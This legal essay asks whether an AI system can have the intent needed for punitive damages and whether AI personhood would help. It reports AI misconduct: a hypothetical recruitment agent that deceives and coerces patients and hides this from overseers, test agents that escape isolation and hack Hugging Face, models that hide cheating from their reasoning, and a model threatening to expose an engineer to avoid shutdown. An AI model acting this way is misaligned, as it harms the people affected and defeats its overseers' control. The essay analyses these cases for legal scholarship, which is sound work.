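If courts keep the mental-state requirement, the participants in the drug trial could try to meet it by pointing to the AI system's own state of mind. The system lied to them, coerced them and hid this from its overseers. If a human recruiter had done the same, a jury could easily have found intent.

The participants would have to show that the system acted intentionally or recklessly, and then that the law attributes the system's state of mind to the company. Neither step requires the system to be a legal person. Under a uniform act that nearly every American state has adopted, software can make a binding contract for the company that uses it, even if no employee looks at the terms. The company is the party to that contract, and the software has no rights or duties under it.

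### Intent as a legal tool

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that courts have never needed to look inside anyone's mind to find intent. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia court enforced a man's signed agreement to sell his farm, even though he said he had been joking, because his words and conduct had seemed serious. Courts also convict companies, which have no minds, of crimes that require intent. On this view, intent is a tool for deciding who bears the consequences of an act, and a court should ask whether treating an AI system's conduct as intentional would serve the purpose of the rule in question. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, also propose a legal fiction for tracing culpability through systems that are not legal persons.

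Gervais and Nay list five factors for courts to weigh: how far the system chose its own methods, whether it kept pursuing its goal when it met obstacles, whether its design led people to rely on it, whether anyone can explain its behaviour, and how risky the setting was. Most of these favour treating the trial agent's conduct as intentional or reckless. Nobody told it to coerce people, it kept trying to fill the trial when honest recruitment failed, and it was dealing with patients.

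Only the factors about methods and persistence, however, concern what the system was trying to do. The factor about explanation even makes a finding of intent easier when nobody knows why the system acted as it did. That may be sensible for deciding who should bear a loss, but it is a poor basis for punitive damages, because most states require clear and convincing evidence of the defendant's state of mind, and a missing explanation is not evidence of malice. Gervais and Nay accept that a system's conduct might count as intentional in tort but not in criminal law, where they think punishment requires somebody who can deserve blame. Punitive damages are a tort remedy, but like criminal penalties they are meant to punish.

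### Two experiments on AI agents

To find out whether AI agents behave in ways that courts treat as signs of intent, Gervais and Nay report two experiments.

In one, an agent had to build a small web server with a login system. The experiment interfered with its work by removing software it needed, denying it access to files, blocking network ports and corrupting its settings. Over 50 trials with different combinations of these faults, the agent almost never just repeated a command that had failed. It tried other methods, sometimes switching to another programming language, and it succeeded more often when all four faults were present than when the interference was mild. In some trials it gave up, but it never replaced the assigned goal with another.

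The other experiment had two agents negotiate a software licence 100 times. One was instructed to minimize cost and obtain the source code, and the other to maximize revenue and protect its intellectual property. Neither received a template or a list of tactics. The agents reached agreement every time, usually in fewer than half the rounds allowed. They invented budget ceilings and claimed cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

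The paper acknowledges that its controlled tests do not represent all AI systems or show consciousness or moral agency. It also discloses that Claude Code, an AI programming agent, designed and ran the experiments and did the initial evaluation of the results with little human steering, so a defence lawyer would want to know who checked the results. Fifty trials are too few to show that agents never change goals, because a system that did so 5 per cent of the time would have about a one-in-thirteen chance of not doing so in any of 50 trials.

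Persistence towards a harmless goal is not malice, which is a bigger problem for the participants. An agent that keeps trying to start a server is carrying out its task, and the experiment did not test what it would do if continuing would hurt someone. The negotiation is closer to the drug trial because the agents made false statements to achieve their goals. But human negotiators often bluff about their budgets, and courts rarely regard that as outrageous.

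The experiments may be more useful as evidence against the people who deploy such systems. Gervais and Nay would look for recklessness in those people's conduct. They argue that as evidence accumulates that agents persist and deceive, a company can less plausibly claim that it did not know, and that refusing to run stress tests may amount to wilful blindness. Because this argument depends on what humans knew, a plaintiff would still need to connect the general evidence to the particular system and danger in the case.

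### Agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, hold that current AI programs do not have intentions in the way humans do. They worry that companies could therefore escape any liability that depends on intent. They propose objective standards, under which courts judge conduct regardless of what anyone actually thought.

Under their proposal, courts would presume, where necessary, that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where the law requires a human to have acted with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, courts would also ask instead whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program had acted reasonably.

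The presumption would cover far too much if courts used it to award punitive damages. It would treat the trial agent as having intended people's illness because it was foreseeable that the drug would make them ill. But it is also foreseeable that a good diagnostic system will miss some tumours, and nobody would say that it intends to miss them. The tort rule that Ayres and Balkin cite in support is much narrower, because it treats someone as intending a result only if he knows that the result is certain, or substantially certain, to follow.

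Replacing recklessness with unreasonableness would, if taken literally, allow punitive damages for ordinary negligence. The essay does not go that far, and comes closest to the question in its discussion of copyright, where a "wilful" infringer can owe up to $150,000 per work. Ayres and Balkin conclude that because a language model has no intentions, nobody can argue that it infringed wilfully, and the legal test should be whether particular humans behaved reasonably. On that reasoning, the model's conduct alone could not justify the higher sum. Even if unreasonable conduct were enough, a company that took reasonable care would still pay only compensation.

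Their case for objective standards is also weaker for punitive damages than for compensation. They argue that the law considers a person's actual state of mind mainly to protect human liberty, since people who fear punishment for honest mistakes may avoid speaking or acting at all. A program has no liberty to protect and no fear of punishment. But the company would pay the punitive damages, and that risk may well make its managers timid. The mental-state requirement also exists to reserve punishment for those who deserve it, and that reason still applies when the defendant uses software.

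### What if a human had done it?

Ramakrishnan thinks doubts about whether AI can have intentions are unfounded. In his view, an agent that can pursue ends in service of its goals can have an intention in the sense the law needs, whether or not it is conscious. For example, an AI agent that hires a hitman has done something that would be an intentional tort if a human did it. He finds negligence harder to apply to a machine. A model may produce a wrong diagnosis without any reasoning that a court could call careless, and comparing its error rate with doctors' is no longer a useful test once most doctors use the same model.

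Ramakrishnan uses the system's intent to describe what the developer must take care to prevent, not to make the developer automatically liable. He does so because negligence law does not cover some harms that intentional torts usually cover. Suppose a user tells an agent to keep an online business profitable, and the agent defrauds a stranger. Even if the developer tested the agent carelessly, the stranger normally cannot recover from the developer, because people have no general duty to avoid causing purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan compares this with a famous stock trader whose escaped parrot says plausible things about the market. The trader owes nothing to people who invest on the parrot's advice, and existing doctrine does not distinguish the two situations. He would have courts recognize a duty to take care not to release agents whose conduct would be an intentional tort or a crime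 if a human engaged in it.

His other proposal is to treat a model's behaving in such a way as a malfunction that lets the plaintiff reach the jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The jury could then find negligence but would not have to. Many states already let a jury infer a product defect from an obvious malfunction. The idea draws on *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), which discusses AI agents' growing ability to do things that would be illegal if humans did them. Legislators have used similar wording. Ramakrishnan notes that California's SB 53 includes among catastrophic risks certain conduct by an AI system that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it.

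The participants in the drug trial would benefit from both proposals. They could show that the system did what would be fraud in a human, and a jury could find the developer negligent on that evidence. But it would not follow that the developer was reckless. A well-tested system does not usually coerce patients, so the malfunction is some evidence that somebody was careless, but not that somebody knew about the danger and ignored it. A developer that investigated thoroughly and one that suppressed a warning could release systems that fail in the same way. Ramakrishnan also thinks courts should ultimately judge the developer's fault, not the model's.

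He leaves anything beyond compensation to legislatures. He suggests they might make a developer that loses a tort case pay extra if it failed to investigate or disclose the harm, or did not hire competent independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, they might also penalize a developer for omitting a precaution that a comparable developer used, if that precaution would plausibly have prevented the catastrophe. These rules would not require malice, and the investigation rule would weaken the incentive to stay ignorant. But a developer that investigated, disclosed and used every precaution its competitors used would owe only compensation, even if a large risk remained.

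### A test for intent

Computer scientists have tried to define intent precisely enough to test for it. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) draws on legal concepts, but its definitions are meant to apply regardless of how an AI works inside. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines intent mathematically. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if, had another action also been guaranteed to produce that outcome, the agent would have had no reason to prefer the action it took.

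Suppose the trial agent values only filling the trial on time, which it scores as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Honest recruitment has a 40 per cent chance of success and coercion a 95 per cent chance, so their expected scores are 0.4 and 0.95. To see whether the agent intended an outcome, compare

expected score of coercion ≤ expected score of honest recruitment, with the outcome fixed as coercion would have produced it

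If we fix the outcome "the trial is full", honest recruitment scores at least 0.95, so the inequality holds and the agent intended to fill the trial. If we fix the outcome "the participants fall ill", honest recruitment still scores only 0.4 and the agent would still prefer coercion, so it did not intend their illness. The full definition also covers cases where several outcomes together give an agent its reason to act, and it excludes any outcome that is not needed to explain the agent's choice.

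The definition counts the means to a goal as intended. The agent would have gained nothing by lying if the participants would have believed the drug was safe anyway, so it intended to create that false belief. This could help the participants in California, where fraud, like malice, is a ground for punitive damages. Under the Civil Code, fraud includes an intentional misrepresentation made to deprive somebody of legal rights, and a patient has a legal right to decide whether to take an experimental drug.

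In practice nobody knows an AI system's scores, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test of whether the system changes what it does when the outcome will happen anyway. They told GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, that the user might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew an aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the prompt added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. On this test, GPT-4 had intended to get the user an ambulance. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses the same definition to measure whether language models show consistent intentions.

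The test can also give the wrong answer. GPT-4 complied when Ward and colleagues asked it to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when they added that the user already knew how to make it. The added sentence probably caused the model to detect what it was translating. A naive reading, however, is that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped once he already knew. An expert witness for the developer would raise this example at trial.

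The behavioural test is also very easy to pass. A thermostat stops heating a room that is already warm, so by this test it intends to warm the room. Ward and colleagues say that ascribing intent to a system makes more sense the more closely it resembles a rational agent. They prove that the two definitions agree for a system that always chooses the best action when its circumstances change and switches to a different action only if that action scores higher. A jury would have to decide whether the trial agent resembled a rational agent closely enough.

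### Conscious disregard without a human mind

These definitions are less useful for recklessness. Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. Under their definition, he did not intend to destroy the car, because destroying it was not one of his reasons for starting the fire. A jury could still award Alice punitive damages. Ashton's category of oblique intent covers Bob, since it includes side effects that an agent knows are almost certain. But recklessness also covers much smaller risks, and illness among the participants may have been only one possible result.

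A court could adapt the behavioural test. Suppose an expert runs the recruitment task many times and changes only what the system reads about the drug's dangers. If the system lies just as often when the drug kills one patient in ten as when it kills one in a million, the risk to patients plays no part in its decision. The expert could then tell the system that an ill patient will count against its own score. If the system then screens out frail patients, this shows that it can use the information about danger and take a simple precaution, but does so only for its own benefit. That looks quite like conscious disregard, and it matches the Restatement (Third)'s elements of knowledge of the risk, a slight burden and indifference.

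The expert's results would be open to challenge because the system might behave differently if it recognized a test, and the developer might have updated or withdrawn it since the trial. A large language model can describe most of the world's drug risks from its training text if somebody asks, but that does not mean it used that information when it decided to lie. Diamantis's example of the woman with $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 applies here too, since having the information is different from drawing the conclusion. A court should therefore ask whether the system used information about the danger during the task, not whether it could have stated the danger if asked.

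Even then, some judges would refuse to call this conscious, because the word normally describes a person who is aware of a danger, and nobody knows whether an AI system is aware of anything. But the law uses awareness to distinguish someone who accepted a risk from someone who overlooked it, and two AI systems can differ in the same way. It is harder to say whether the system that accepted the risk deserves punishment any more than the one that overlooked it.

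### The system's own reasoning as evidence

Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they act. If the trial agent had written that it would deny the side effects because patients refuse when they learn about them, the participants would have something like the internal memo that plaintiffs hope to find in a company's files. The federal hearsay rules would probably not exclude it, because they apply only to statements by a person.

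A system's written reasoning does not always include what influenced its answer. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. OpenAI researchers reported more positive findings in *Monitoring Monitorability*, published at the end of 2025. Reading a model's reasoning generally revealed misbehaviour better than watching only its actions and answers, though not perfectly.

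If a system's recorded reasoning contains an explicit plan to deceive, and the system then carries out the deception, that is strong evidence that it was pursuing the plan. Reasoning that looks innocent is much weaker evidence of innocence, because the system may have left out what mattered, so a jury should not treat it as a defence.

Developers also have some control over these records. In another 2025 study, OpenAI researchers penalized a model during training whenever its reasoning showed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. The model often went on cheating but stopped writing that it intended to. If juries awarded punitive damages based on incriminating reasoning, a developer could reduce its liability by training its systems to leave incriminating statements out of their reasoning, or by keeping fewer records. Either would deprive safety researchers of useful evidence. A legislature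 that wanted courts to consider a system's intent would need to require developers to preserve these records, and perhaps to disclose whether they had used them in training.

### The attack on Hugging Face

A real incident shows what a court would have to decide. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, had exchanged messages on an unauthorized board. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

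An innocent-sounding motive like that one doesn't make an act unintentional. A student who breaks into a teacher's office to find out how she marks essays has still broken in on purpose, even if he leaves the answer sheet alone. If the agents attacked to learn about the scoring, the break-in was a means to that end, so it would be intended under Ward and colleagues' definition. Any harm to Hugging Face would not be, unless the agents needed that harm to get what they wanted.

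For punitive damages, the agents' motive would matter less than what they recognized about their target. If their reasoning showed they knew the servers belonged to an outside company that had not agreed to the test, a jury could find that they disregarded that company's rights. If they thought the servers were part of the exercise, they made a mistake. One agent might also have found the weakness while another realized who owned the servers, which would raise the collective-knowledge problem again, with software in place of employees.

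A court could avoid most of this by asking what OpenAI's staff knew about the agents and how carefully they had isolated them. A judge would probably prefer these questions because they are more familiar.

### What courts have decided

Courts have so far looked for the relevant state of mind in humans. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at Quoine, a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange, caused trading programs to exchange coins at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2, the firm that had profited, sued. Quoine argued that the trades were void because B2C2 knew of the mistake. Software had made the trades without human involvement, so Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer of B2C2's software had known, and ruled for B2C2. One judge dissented and would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

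The programs in *Quoine* followed fixed rules, and the trial judge remarked that the law might have to develop for an AI that could be said to have a mind of its own. Looking at the programmer's state of mind works badly for the trial agent because nobody wrote a rule telling it to coerce patients. The developer's engineers may have known nothing about its plan, in which case the *Quoine* approach would leave the participants with no guilty state of mind to point to.

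In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because its chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada argued, as the tribunal understood it, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages. The decision shows that a company cannot easily avoid liability for what its chatbot says, but the tribunal did not need to decide whether the chatbot intended anything.

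In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley claims that Workday's screening software discriminated against him when he applied for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 a federal judge in California held that the company, not its software, could be liable as an agent of the employers, because they had allegedly delegated the task of rejecting applicants to Workday. She allowed his claims about the software's discriminatory effects to proceed. Such claims do not require proof of intent.

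A Georgia case dealt more directly with the state of mind needed for punitive damages. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights foundation. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 the judge ruled for the company on several grounds. One was that OpenAI's general knowledge that ChatGPT makes mistakes was not clear and convincing evidence that it knew this statement was probably false. The judge considered only OpenAI's knowledge and did not attribute any to ChatGPT. If other judges follow her, plaintiffs will have trouble using a developer's general warnings to prove recklessness.

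### From the system to the company

Even if a court found that the trial agent acted intentionally, the participants would still have to persuade it to attribute that intent to the company. Under the broad rule of vicarious liability, they would have a good argument by analogy. The agent lied to get the company's work done, and a human who did the same would have been acting within the scope of employment. If the argument succeeded, the company would owe punitive damages even if everyone there had been careful. *Haslip*, the case of the dishonest insurance agent, suggests that the Constitution would allow this.

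But the insurance agent in *Haslip* was a person. The American Law Institute's 2006 summary of agency law treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, not as agents. Gervais and Nay reply that courts can attribute conduct to the company behind a system without treating the system as a legal person. That works for contracts and compensation, where the company's own decision to use the software is enough. Punitive damages under the broad rule require that somebody acted with malice or recklessness, and a tool cannot do that. A court would have to treat the system as an employee for this purpose alone, which would extend the law considerably.

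Vicarious liability may also fall on the wrong company for Weil's purposes. If a hospital licensed the system and ran the trial, the system was working for the hospital. Ramakrishnan points out that once a model leaves its developer's control, it no longer acts on the developer's behalf. The hospital might then pay punitive damages while the developer, which could have prevented the deception during training, paid none. He also notes that vicarious liability covers only conduct within the scope of the assigned task. An agent sent to buy party supplies probably acts outside that scope if it defrauds an unrelated person along the way, so the most surprising misbehaviour might produce no liability.

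Under the complicity rule, the participants would need to connect the company's management with the deception, which managers did not authorize. If managers had known from tests that the system was deceptive, they might have been reckless in using it, but the participants would then be proving human fault and would not need to prove the system's intent. The participants would have a stronger case if managers learned of the deception afterwards and approved it, for example by keeping the coerced patients in the trial to use their data. The system's intent might then matter, because it would help to show that the managers had approved a fraud rather than just an error.

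The remaining possibility is that the system was part of management. California's section 3294(b) refers to an "officer, director, or managing agent". Software could not be an officer or director under ordinary company law, but the California Supreme Court defined a managing agent by what the person does. In *White*, a supervisor qualified because she ran eight stores and her superiors left most decisions to her. An AI system that chose the hospitals for a trial, set the recruitment rules and instructed human staff might have at least as much discretion. Its decision to coerce reluctant patients might count as company policy for that trial.

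The complicity rule encourages companies to choose their managers carefully, which supports extending it to AI systems, because companies should be just as careful about which systems they put in charge of patients. But the rule also protects employers who are personally innocent, which weighs against extending it. A judge could reasonably conclude that legislators writing about officers, directors and managing agents meant people, and most judges probably would, at least while humans still approve a company's important decisions. A company that left those decisions to an AI system would have a weaker argument, because accepting it would let the company avoid punitive damages by having no human managers in the relevant part of its business.

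### Is it fair to punish a careful company?

A developer that had tested the trial agent thoroughly, installed a monitor and fixed every problem it found would object that it had done nothing to deserve punishment, and that the system did not deserve it either, because a machine cannot deserve anything. By contrast, when an employer pays punitive damages for a malicious dog handler's conduct, there is at least a person who acted outrageously.

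In states with the broad rule, the participants can reply by comparing the system with the human it replaced. If a human recruiter had coerced patients, the company would owe punitive damages however carefully it had chosen and supervised him, but if software does the same, the company owes only compensation. The company would therefore benefit from replacing people with machines. Ayres and Balkin argue that people should generally not be able to reduce their duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one. They were writing about ordinary liability, but the same argument could apply to punitive damages.

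The comparison does not help in states with the complicity rule, because there a careful company would not owe punitive damages for the recruiter either. It also does not address the part of the objection about desert. The participants can answer that part better if they rely on deterrence. A human recruiter has his own reasons not to coerce patients, since he could lose his job, pay damages or go to prison. The threat of a lawsuit does not deter an AI system in that way, so preventing harm depends more on the company's incentives. The company also has more influence over the system than over an employee, particularly if it trained the system itself.

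This is a reasonable argument for making the company pay more, but it depends little on the system's intent. A company should have the same incentive to prevent a dangerous failure whether the system lied to patients or gave them the wrong dose. If deterrence is the aim, a rule based on the size of the risk is more direct than one that first requires a jury to find malice in software. The advantage of looking for intent is that it might let a court award punitive damages against a careful company without abolishing the mental-state requirement, but only when the system's conduct looked deliberate. Many of the near misses that worry Weil, including the drug trial, are of that kind.

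## Would making the AI system a legal person help?

Legal personhood would let the participants in the drug trial sue the AI system and would help them sue the company under the broad rule of vicarious liability. The American Law Institute's summary of agency law treats software as a tool because only a person can be an agent, but it defines a person as any entity that can legally hold rights and incur obligations. If the AI system met that definition, a court could treat it like a human recruiter and make the company pay punitive damages for the system's malice.

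The participants would still have to prove the malice, though, and a judgment against the agent would be worth nothing unless it had money.

### A bundle of rights and duties

A legal person is any entity with at least one legal right or duty, according to Davis in *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed*. Davis is a lawyer for the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American group that sues on behalf of captive animals. A company can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, but it cannot vote or marry. Utah treats pets as legal persons only to ensure that money left for their care is spent on it.

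The law can also impose duties without granting rights. In *United States v. Amy* (1859), a court convicted an enslaved woman of stealing a letter from the mail, although the law denied her almost every right a person has. The defence argued that she was legally property and so could not be a "person" under the criminal statute. Chief Justice Roger Taney, who heard the case, rejected that argument.

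A legislature could therefore give an AI system a few parts of legal personhood and withhold the rest, including rights such as free speech and voting that are irrelevant to punitive damages. The relevant parts are a duty to obey tort law, the capacity to be sued and the ability to own property.

### Reasons for conferring personhood

Most legal writers who take AI personhood seriously think it should depend on whether it would be useful. In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could manage a trust. One objection was that an AI could not cover the losses if it managed the money badly, and Solum replied that it could carry insurance. Samir Chopra and Laurence White, in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), also judged personhood by its usefulness. They saw no need for it in most commercial dealings, where courts could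 treat software as the agent of whoever uses it.

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing the damage they caused. The suggestion caused a backlash among technologists, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (Ehrett, 2026), a paper for a conservative think tank that opposes AI personhood. The Commission did not take up the idea, and in 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

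Other writers start from moral status. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, has argued that a sentient AI might deserve rights like those of humans or companies. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 per cent that AI systems will have some "inner experience" within a decade. But moral status is mainly a reason to protect a being, and the participants want to make the trial agent pay. Moral status would matter to them only if they wanted retribution, which makes little sense against something that cannot suffer or deserve anything.

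Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2015 that an AI system could get most of the benefits of personhood under existing company law. A founder would set up a limited liability company with an operating agreement that required it to act on the software's output. The founder would then resign, leaving the company with no human members. Under the model statute that many states follow, a company dissolves after 90 days without members, but Bayern thought the operating agreement could override that rule. Critics reply that courts would not read the statutes that way. Even if Bayern is right, the legal person would be the company, not the software.

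### A person without a mind

Making an AI system a legal person would not settle whether it can have intent. A newborn baby is a legal person and can inherit a house, but cannot act with malice. Intent does not require personhood either, since a dog may intend to bite someone. Companies are legal persons, but courts still have to look for malice in the people who work for them.

A statute that made the trial agent a person would settle whether anyone could sue it, but not whether it had acted intentionally or recklessly. A jury would still have to decide that from the same evidence, such as the agent's written reasoning and how it behaved when an expert varied the danger to patients.

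Legal personhood achieves little by itself, as Bayern's company shows. If such a company ran the drug trial, the participants could sue it for compensation because it is already a legal person. But if the court looked for a guilty human whose state of mind it could attribute to the company, as courts usually do, it would find none. The company would then escape punitive damages unless the court accepted that software could satisfy the malice requirement, and a court that accepted this could apply the same reasoning to an ordinary developer.

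### Claims that negligence law does not cover

Personhood would give some victims a claim they do not have now. Ramakrishnan describes a shop that uses an AI agent to lock in suspected shoplifters. The agent detains an innocent customer because its developer never tested it properly. False imprisonment is an intentional tort, and most courts recognise no duty of care to avoid causing it by accident, so the customer has no claim against the developer. Ramakrishnan calls such gaps a "remedial black hole". Other examples include fraud by an AI agent, and severe distress to a child whom a chatbot has drawn into sexual conversations.

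If the shop's agent were a legal person, the customer could sue it for false imprisonment, but it would have no money to pay the judgment. Ramakrishnan thinks vicarious liability could fill most of these gaps, and a court would only need to ask whether the agent's conduct would have been a tort if a human had done it. He still prefers to widen the developer's duty of care. Other businesses may also be at fault, such as a testing firm that missed the danger or a supplier of bad training data, and it would be odd to call either of them the agent's employer.

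### Which system is the defendant?

A developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once. If the participants sued "the trial agent", the defendant could be the copy that ran their trial, every copy of that model, or the product, which the developer sells in successive versions under one name.

The single copy probably stopped running when the trial ended. The model may also be scheduling operations at hundreds of hospitals, so an order to shut it down would hurt patients and staff who had nothing to do with the trial. By the time of the judgment, the product might be a new version that has never deceived anyone.

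Another of Ramakrishnan's examples shows how a developer could exploit this. A user tells one chatbot things that suggest she is suicidal. A week later she returns to the same website and talks to a different model, which tells her the heights of nearby buildings. The second model had no reason for suspicion, and the first gave her no dangerous information. If the law judges each model separately, the developer faces less risk of liability than if it had offered a single model, even though it could have monitored both conversations. Ramakrishnan is criticizing vicarious liability, but the problem would be just as bad if each model were a legal person.

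Companies avoid most of this difficulty because a public register records which ones exist. A legislature could set up a similar register for AI systems. The European Parliament's resolution suggested giving each robot a registration number that would link it to a compensation fund. But if the developer could choose what to register, it might register every deployment as a separate person with a few thousand dollars in assets.

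### Would punishment change the system's behaviour?

Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, in *Remedies for Robots* (2019), argue that the threat of damages affects a robot only if somebody has built that cost into its decisions. The trial agent's goal was to fill the trial. Unless somebody had also designed it to take money into account, it would have behaved the same whether the possible award was $20 or $20 million.

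A court might instead order changes to the software. Lemley and Casey describe engineers who were training a drone to fly to the centre of a circle. Whenever it left the circle, they switched it off and somebody carried it back inside to start again. The drone learned to leave when it was near the edge, because that had become the quickest way to the middle. The engineers considered leaving the circle a failure, but their response rewarded the drone for it. A judge who ordered retraining could make the same mistake with a far more complicated system, and would need the developer's engineers to discover it.

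Retraining may well be the right response after the drug trial, but it is closer to repairing a machine than to punishing a wrongdoer. It also doesn't require making the AI system a legal person, since a court can order the developer to do it.

Lemley and Casey call a court-ordered shutdown the "robot death penalty". Shutdown stops the system from doing more harm, and it might deter a system that wanted to keep running. But it would also give such a system a reason to hide its misconduct or resist its overseers. Claude Opus 4's threats to reveal an engineer's affair suggest that this risk should be taken seriously.

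Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, consider the idea of criminal punishment more sympathetically. Their opening example is the Random Darknet Shopper, an art project in which a program received $100 in bitcoin every week to spend on an online market. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. Swiss police seized the program and its purchases, and later returned everything except the Ecstasy. It is unclear whether the program could have learned anything from the seizure.

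Abbott and Sarch focus mainly on what they call hard AI crimes, where a machine does something that would be a crime if a human did it and no identifiable person is to blame. They argue that punishing the system in these cases would be coherent, because the law already convicts companies and sometimes doesn't require proof of a guilty mind. Punishment could express condemnation on the victims' behalf and have some general deterrent effect. It might fall on the people or companies behind the system, who can respond to incentives even if the system can't.

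Abbott and Sarch nevertheless reject the idea because of its drawbacks. Punishing a system can hurt innocent people who own it or depend on it. It could also lead to what they call rights creep, in which an entity treated as a person for punishment begins to claim a person's rights. American companies have gained broad rights to free speech in this way, and Character Technologies argued in the Garcia case that the First Amendment protects speech whether or not a human produced it. Abbott and Sarch would instead make modest changes to the criminal law that applies to humans, and perhaps expand civil liability. Weil's proposal is a form of civil liability, so their reasoning favors the company, rather than the AI system, as the defendant.

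### Would personhood shield the developer?

Ehrett puts shielding AI companies from liability first among the likely effects of AI personhood. Suppose the developer in the drug trial has $100 billion in assets, and the law lets it set up the trial agent as a separate legal person with $50 million of its own. The participants win $10 million in compensation and $2 billion in punitive damages. If only the agent is liable, they collect $50 million and the developer keeps the rest of its money. The developer would then have almost no financial reason to care about the larger risk, which is the problem Weil set out to solve.

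The Law Commission of England and Wales raised the same concern in a July 2025 discussion paper, *AI and the Law*. The paper described legal personality as a potentially radical option for dealing with harms for which nobody is liable, and warned that developers might use AI systems to shield themselves from liability. It made no proposal and did not consider current systems advanced enough for that status, but thought the option worth discussing because the technology was changing quickly.

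Legal personhood for an AI system does not have to shield its developer from liability. Human employees are legal persons, and their employers still pay for the torts they commit at work. A legislature could likewise make developers liable for everything an AI person owes, but personhood would then be largely redundant, because the people harmed would still collect from the developer.

The danger is not unique to AI, because a developer can already put a risky project into a subsidiary with few assets, and American courts only occasionally make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts. Personhood would be worse in one respect, because a jury could divide blame between the developer and its own product. In *Benavides*, Tesla owed $42.57 million in compensation for its 33 per cent of the responsibility. If Autopilot had been a legal person, the jury might have assigned it 23 per cent and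 Tesla 10, which would have reduced what Tesla owed to $12.9 million unless the law also made it pay Autopilot's share.

California has tried to prevent a version of this argument with AB 316, which bans the defence that an AI acted autonomously. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, as Random Lengths News' *Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Children Online From AI* (2025) reported. The law covers companies that modify or use an AI as well as its developer, but it does not make any of them automatically liable. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another person or entity was at fault. If California ever made AI systems legal persons, a developer could try to argue that its own system was the entity at fault, and a court would have to decide whether AB 316 bars that argument.

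AB 316 does not help the participants prove malice either, because section 3294 still requires a guilty officer, director or managing agent.

### Capital, insurance and AI rights

A legislature could deal with the shielding problem by requiring every AI person to hold capital or insurance. If the trial agent had to hold $2 billion before anyone could use it, the participants could collect the full award. The money would come from the developer or its investors, so they would have a reason to make the agent safer. Keeping the money separate would also protect the participants if the developer went bankrupt, because its other creditors could not take it.

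But the benefit comes from the requirement, and a legislature could impose it on the developer without creating a new kind of person. A trust fund or an insurance policy would also keep the money separate. AI persons would face the same limits as developers. If insurers will cover only about $10 billion, no rule about personhood will produce $1 trillion after a catastrophe. The European Parliament's resolution also suggested that manufacturers and owners who paid into a compensation fund might receive limited liability in return. That is reasonable for a robot that might break someone's leg, but for a system that might cause a catastrophe, it would leave everyone else bearing most of the risk.

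Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a different case for AI personhood in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). The paper considers future systems that can pursue long-term plans and have goals that conflict with ours. Humans could switch such a system off or retrain it at any time, and it could not rely on any promise they made. In the paper's model, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Salib and Goldstein would therefore give these systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue in tort. Humans and AI systems could then profit from many small trades, and each side would lose the gains from future trade if they went to war.

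Damages might deter an AI system that had savings to lose, though they could never deter the trial agent. This is the most promising argument for treating an AI system as a defendant, but it depends on the system wanting what money can buy. A system with $5 million in savings, like a small company, would also have nothing more to lose once the damage passed that amount, and a judgment would not deter a system that expected to take over the world.

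The proposal also does little to influence the developer's choices before release, which are Weil's concern. Damages paid from the system's own savings would affect those choices only to the extent that the developer would otherwise have had the money.

### What the Thaler cases decided

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, has brought the best-known lawsuits about the legal status of AI. He applied for patents on a food container and a flashing emergency light, naming his AI system DABUS as the sole inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the federal appeals court for patent cases ruled against him because the Patent Act requires an inventor to be an "individual", which the court held means a human being. The court did not decide whether a human who invents something with an AI's help can get a patent.

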